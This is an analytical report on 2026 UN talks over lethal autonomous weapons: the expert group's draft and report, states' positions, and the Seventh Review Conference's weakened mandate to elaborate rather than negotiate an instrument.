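On 3 September, during the final week, the Chair weakened the draft somewhat by removing a paragraph on making and acquiring unlawful weapons. He explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations (United Nations). Switzerland called the remaining text a minimum basis for moving forward, and Austria regretted the deletion. Canada and South Korea were ready to accept it.

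The group adopted its report on 5 September. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the agreement among 128 countries as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Türkiye had already stated for the record that the text created no new legal obligations and should not be read as requiring constant direct human control.

States then had to decide what to do with it at the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in November. Russia and the United States had long argued that existing law was sufficient, as ThePrint reported in March. This argument has some merit, because the law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon, and a definition that covered the wrong missiles could discourage states from using their more precise ones. Ukraine, which is fighting a war with such technology, reminded delegates that an instrument would work only if states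 were ready to accept it.

Supporters of a treaty replied that governments had not written the existing rules with automated targeting decisions in mind. Jurist names Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama as the leaders of the effort. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. On 31 August, before the Chair's cuts, the coalition told delegates that the draft elements, even if they became rules, would be only a "bare minimum" for protecting civilians, according to the United Nations transcript. It objected that the draft elements did not deal with weapons that target people.

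The general rule against indiscriminate attacks sets no numerical limit on how long a munition may search or how large an area it may cover. The treaty's supporters are right that this leaves a gap, but it is less certain that a treaty would fill it. Any treaty would probably build on the September definition, which took years to negotiate and still left the length of a search unresolved.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), whose publisher favours a treaty, describes the conference in detail. At first, most states that spoke backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia said that existing law covered the weapons, and its delegation reportedly had no instructions to agree to "negotiations" of any kind.

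The pro-treaty states made concessions through the last night. The proposed protocol became "an instrument", possibly with both binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the text on the screen still included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

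The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to draft the instrument. Only then will states decide whether to make it a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) quotes the Swiss foreign ministry calling this "a significant step forward". The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, and repeated its call for "meaningful human control".

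The Swiss assessment has some basis, because the group's previous mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument and the new one is to write the instrument. But the group still works by consensus, so Russia, the United States or any other party can refuse to make the result binding or insist on an exclusion wide enough to cover its own munitions.

Løvold concluded that states serious about protecting people from these weapons would have to pursue rules outside the CCW. Governments negotiated the cluster munitions treaty that way after CCW talks stalled. A majority could do the same and adopt Brazil's wording on time and circumstances without Russian or American consent, but the treaty would bind only the states that joined it.
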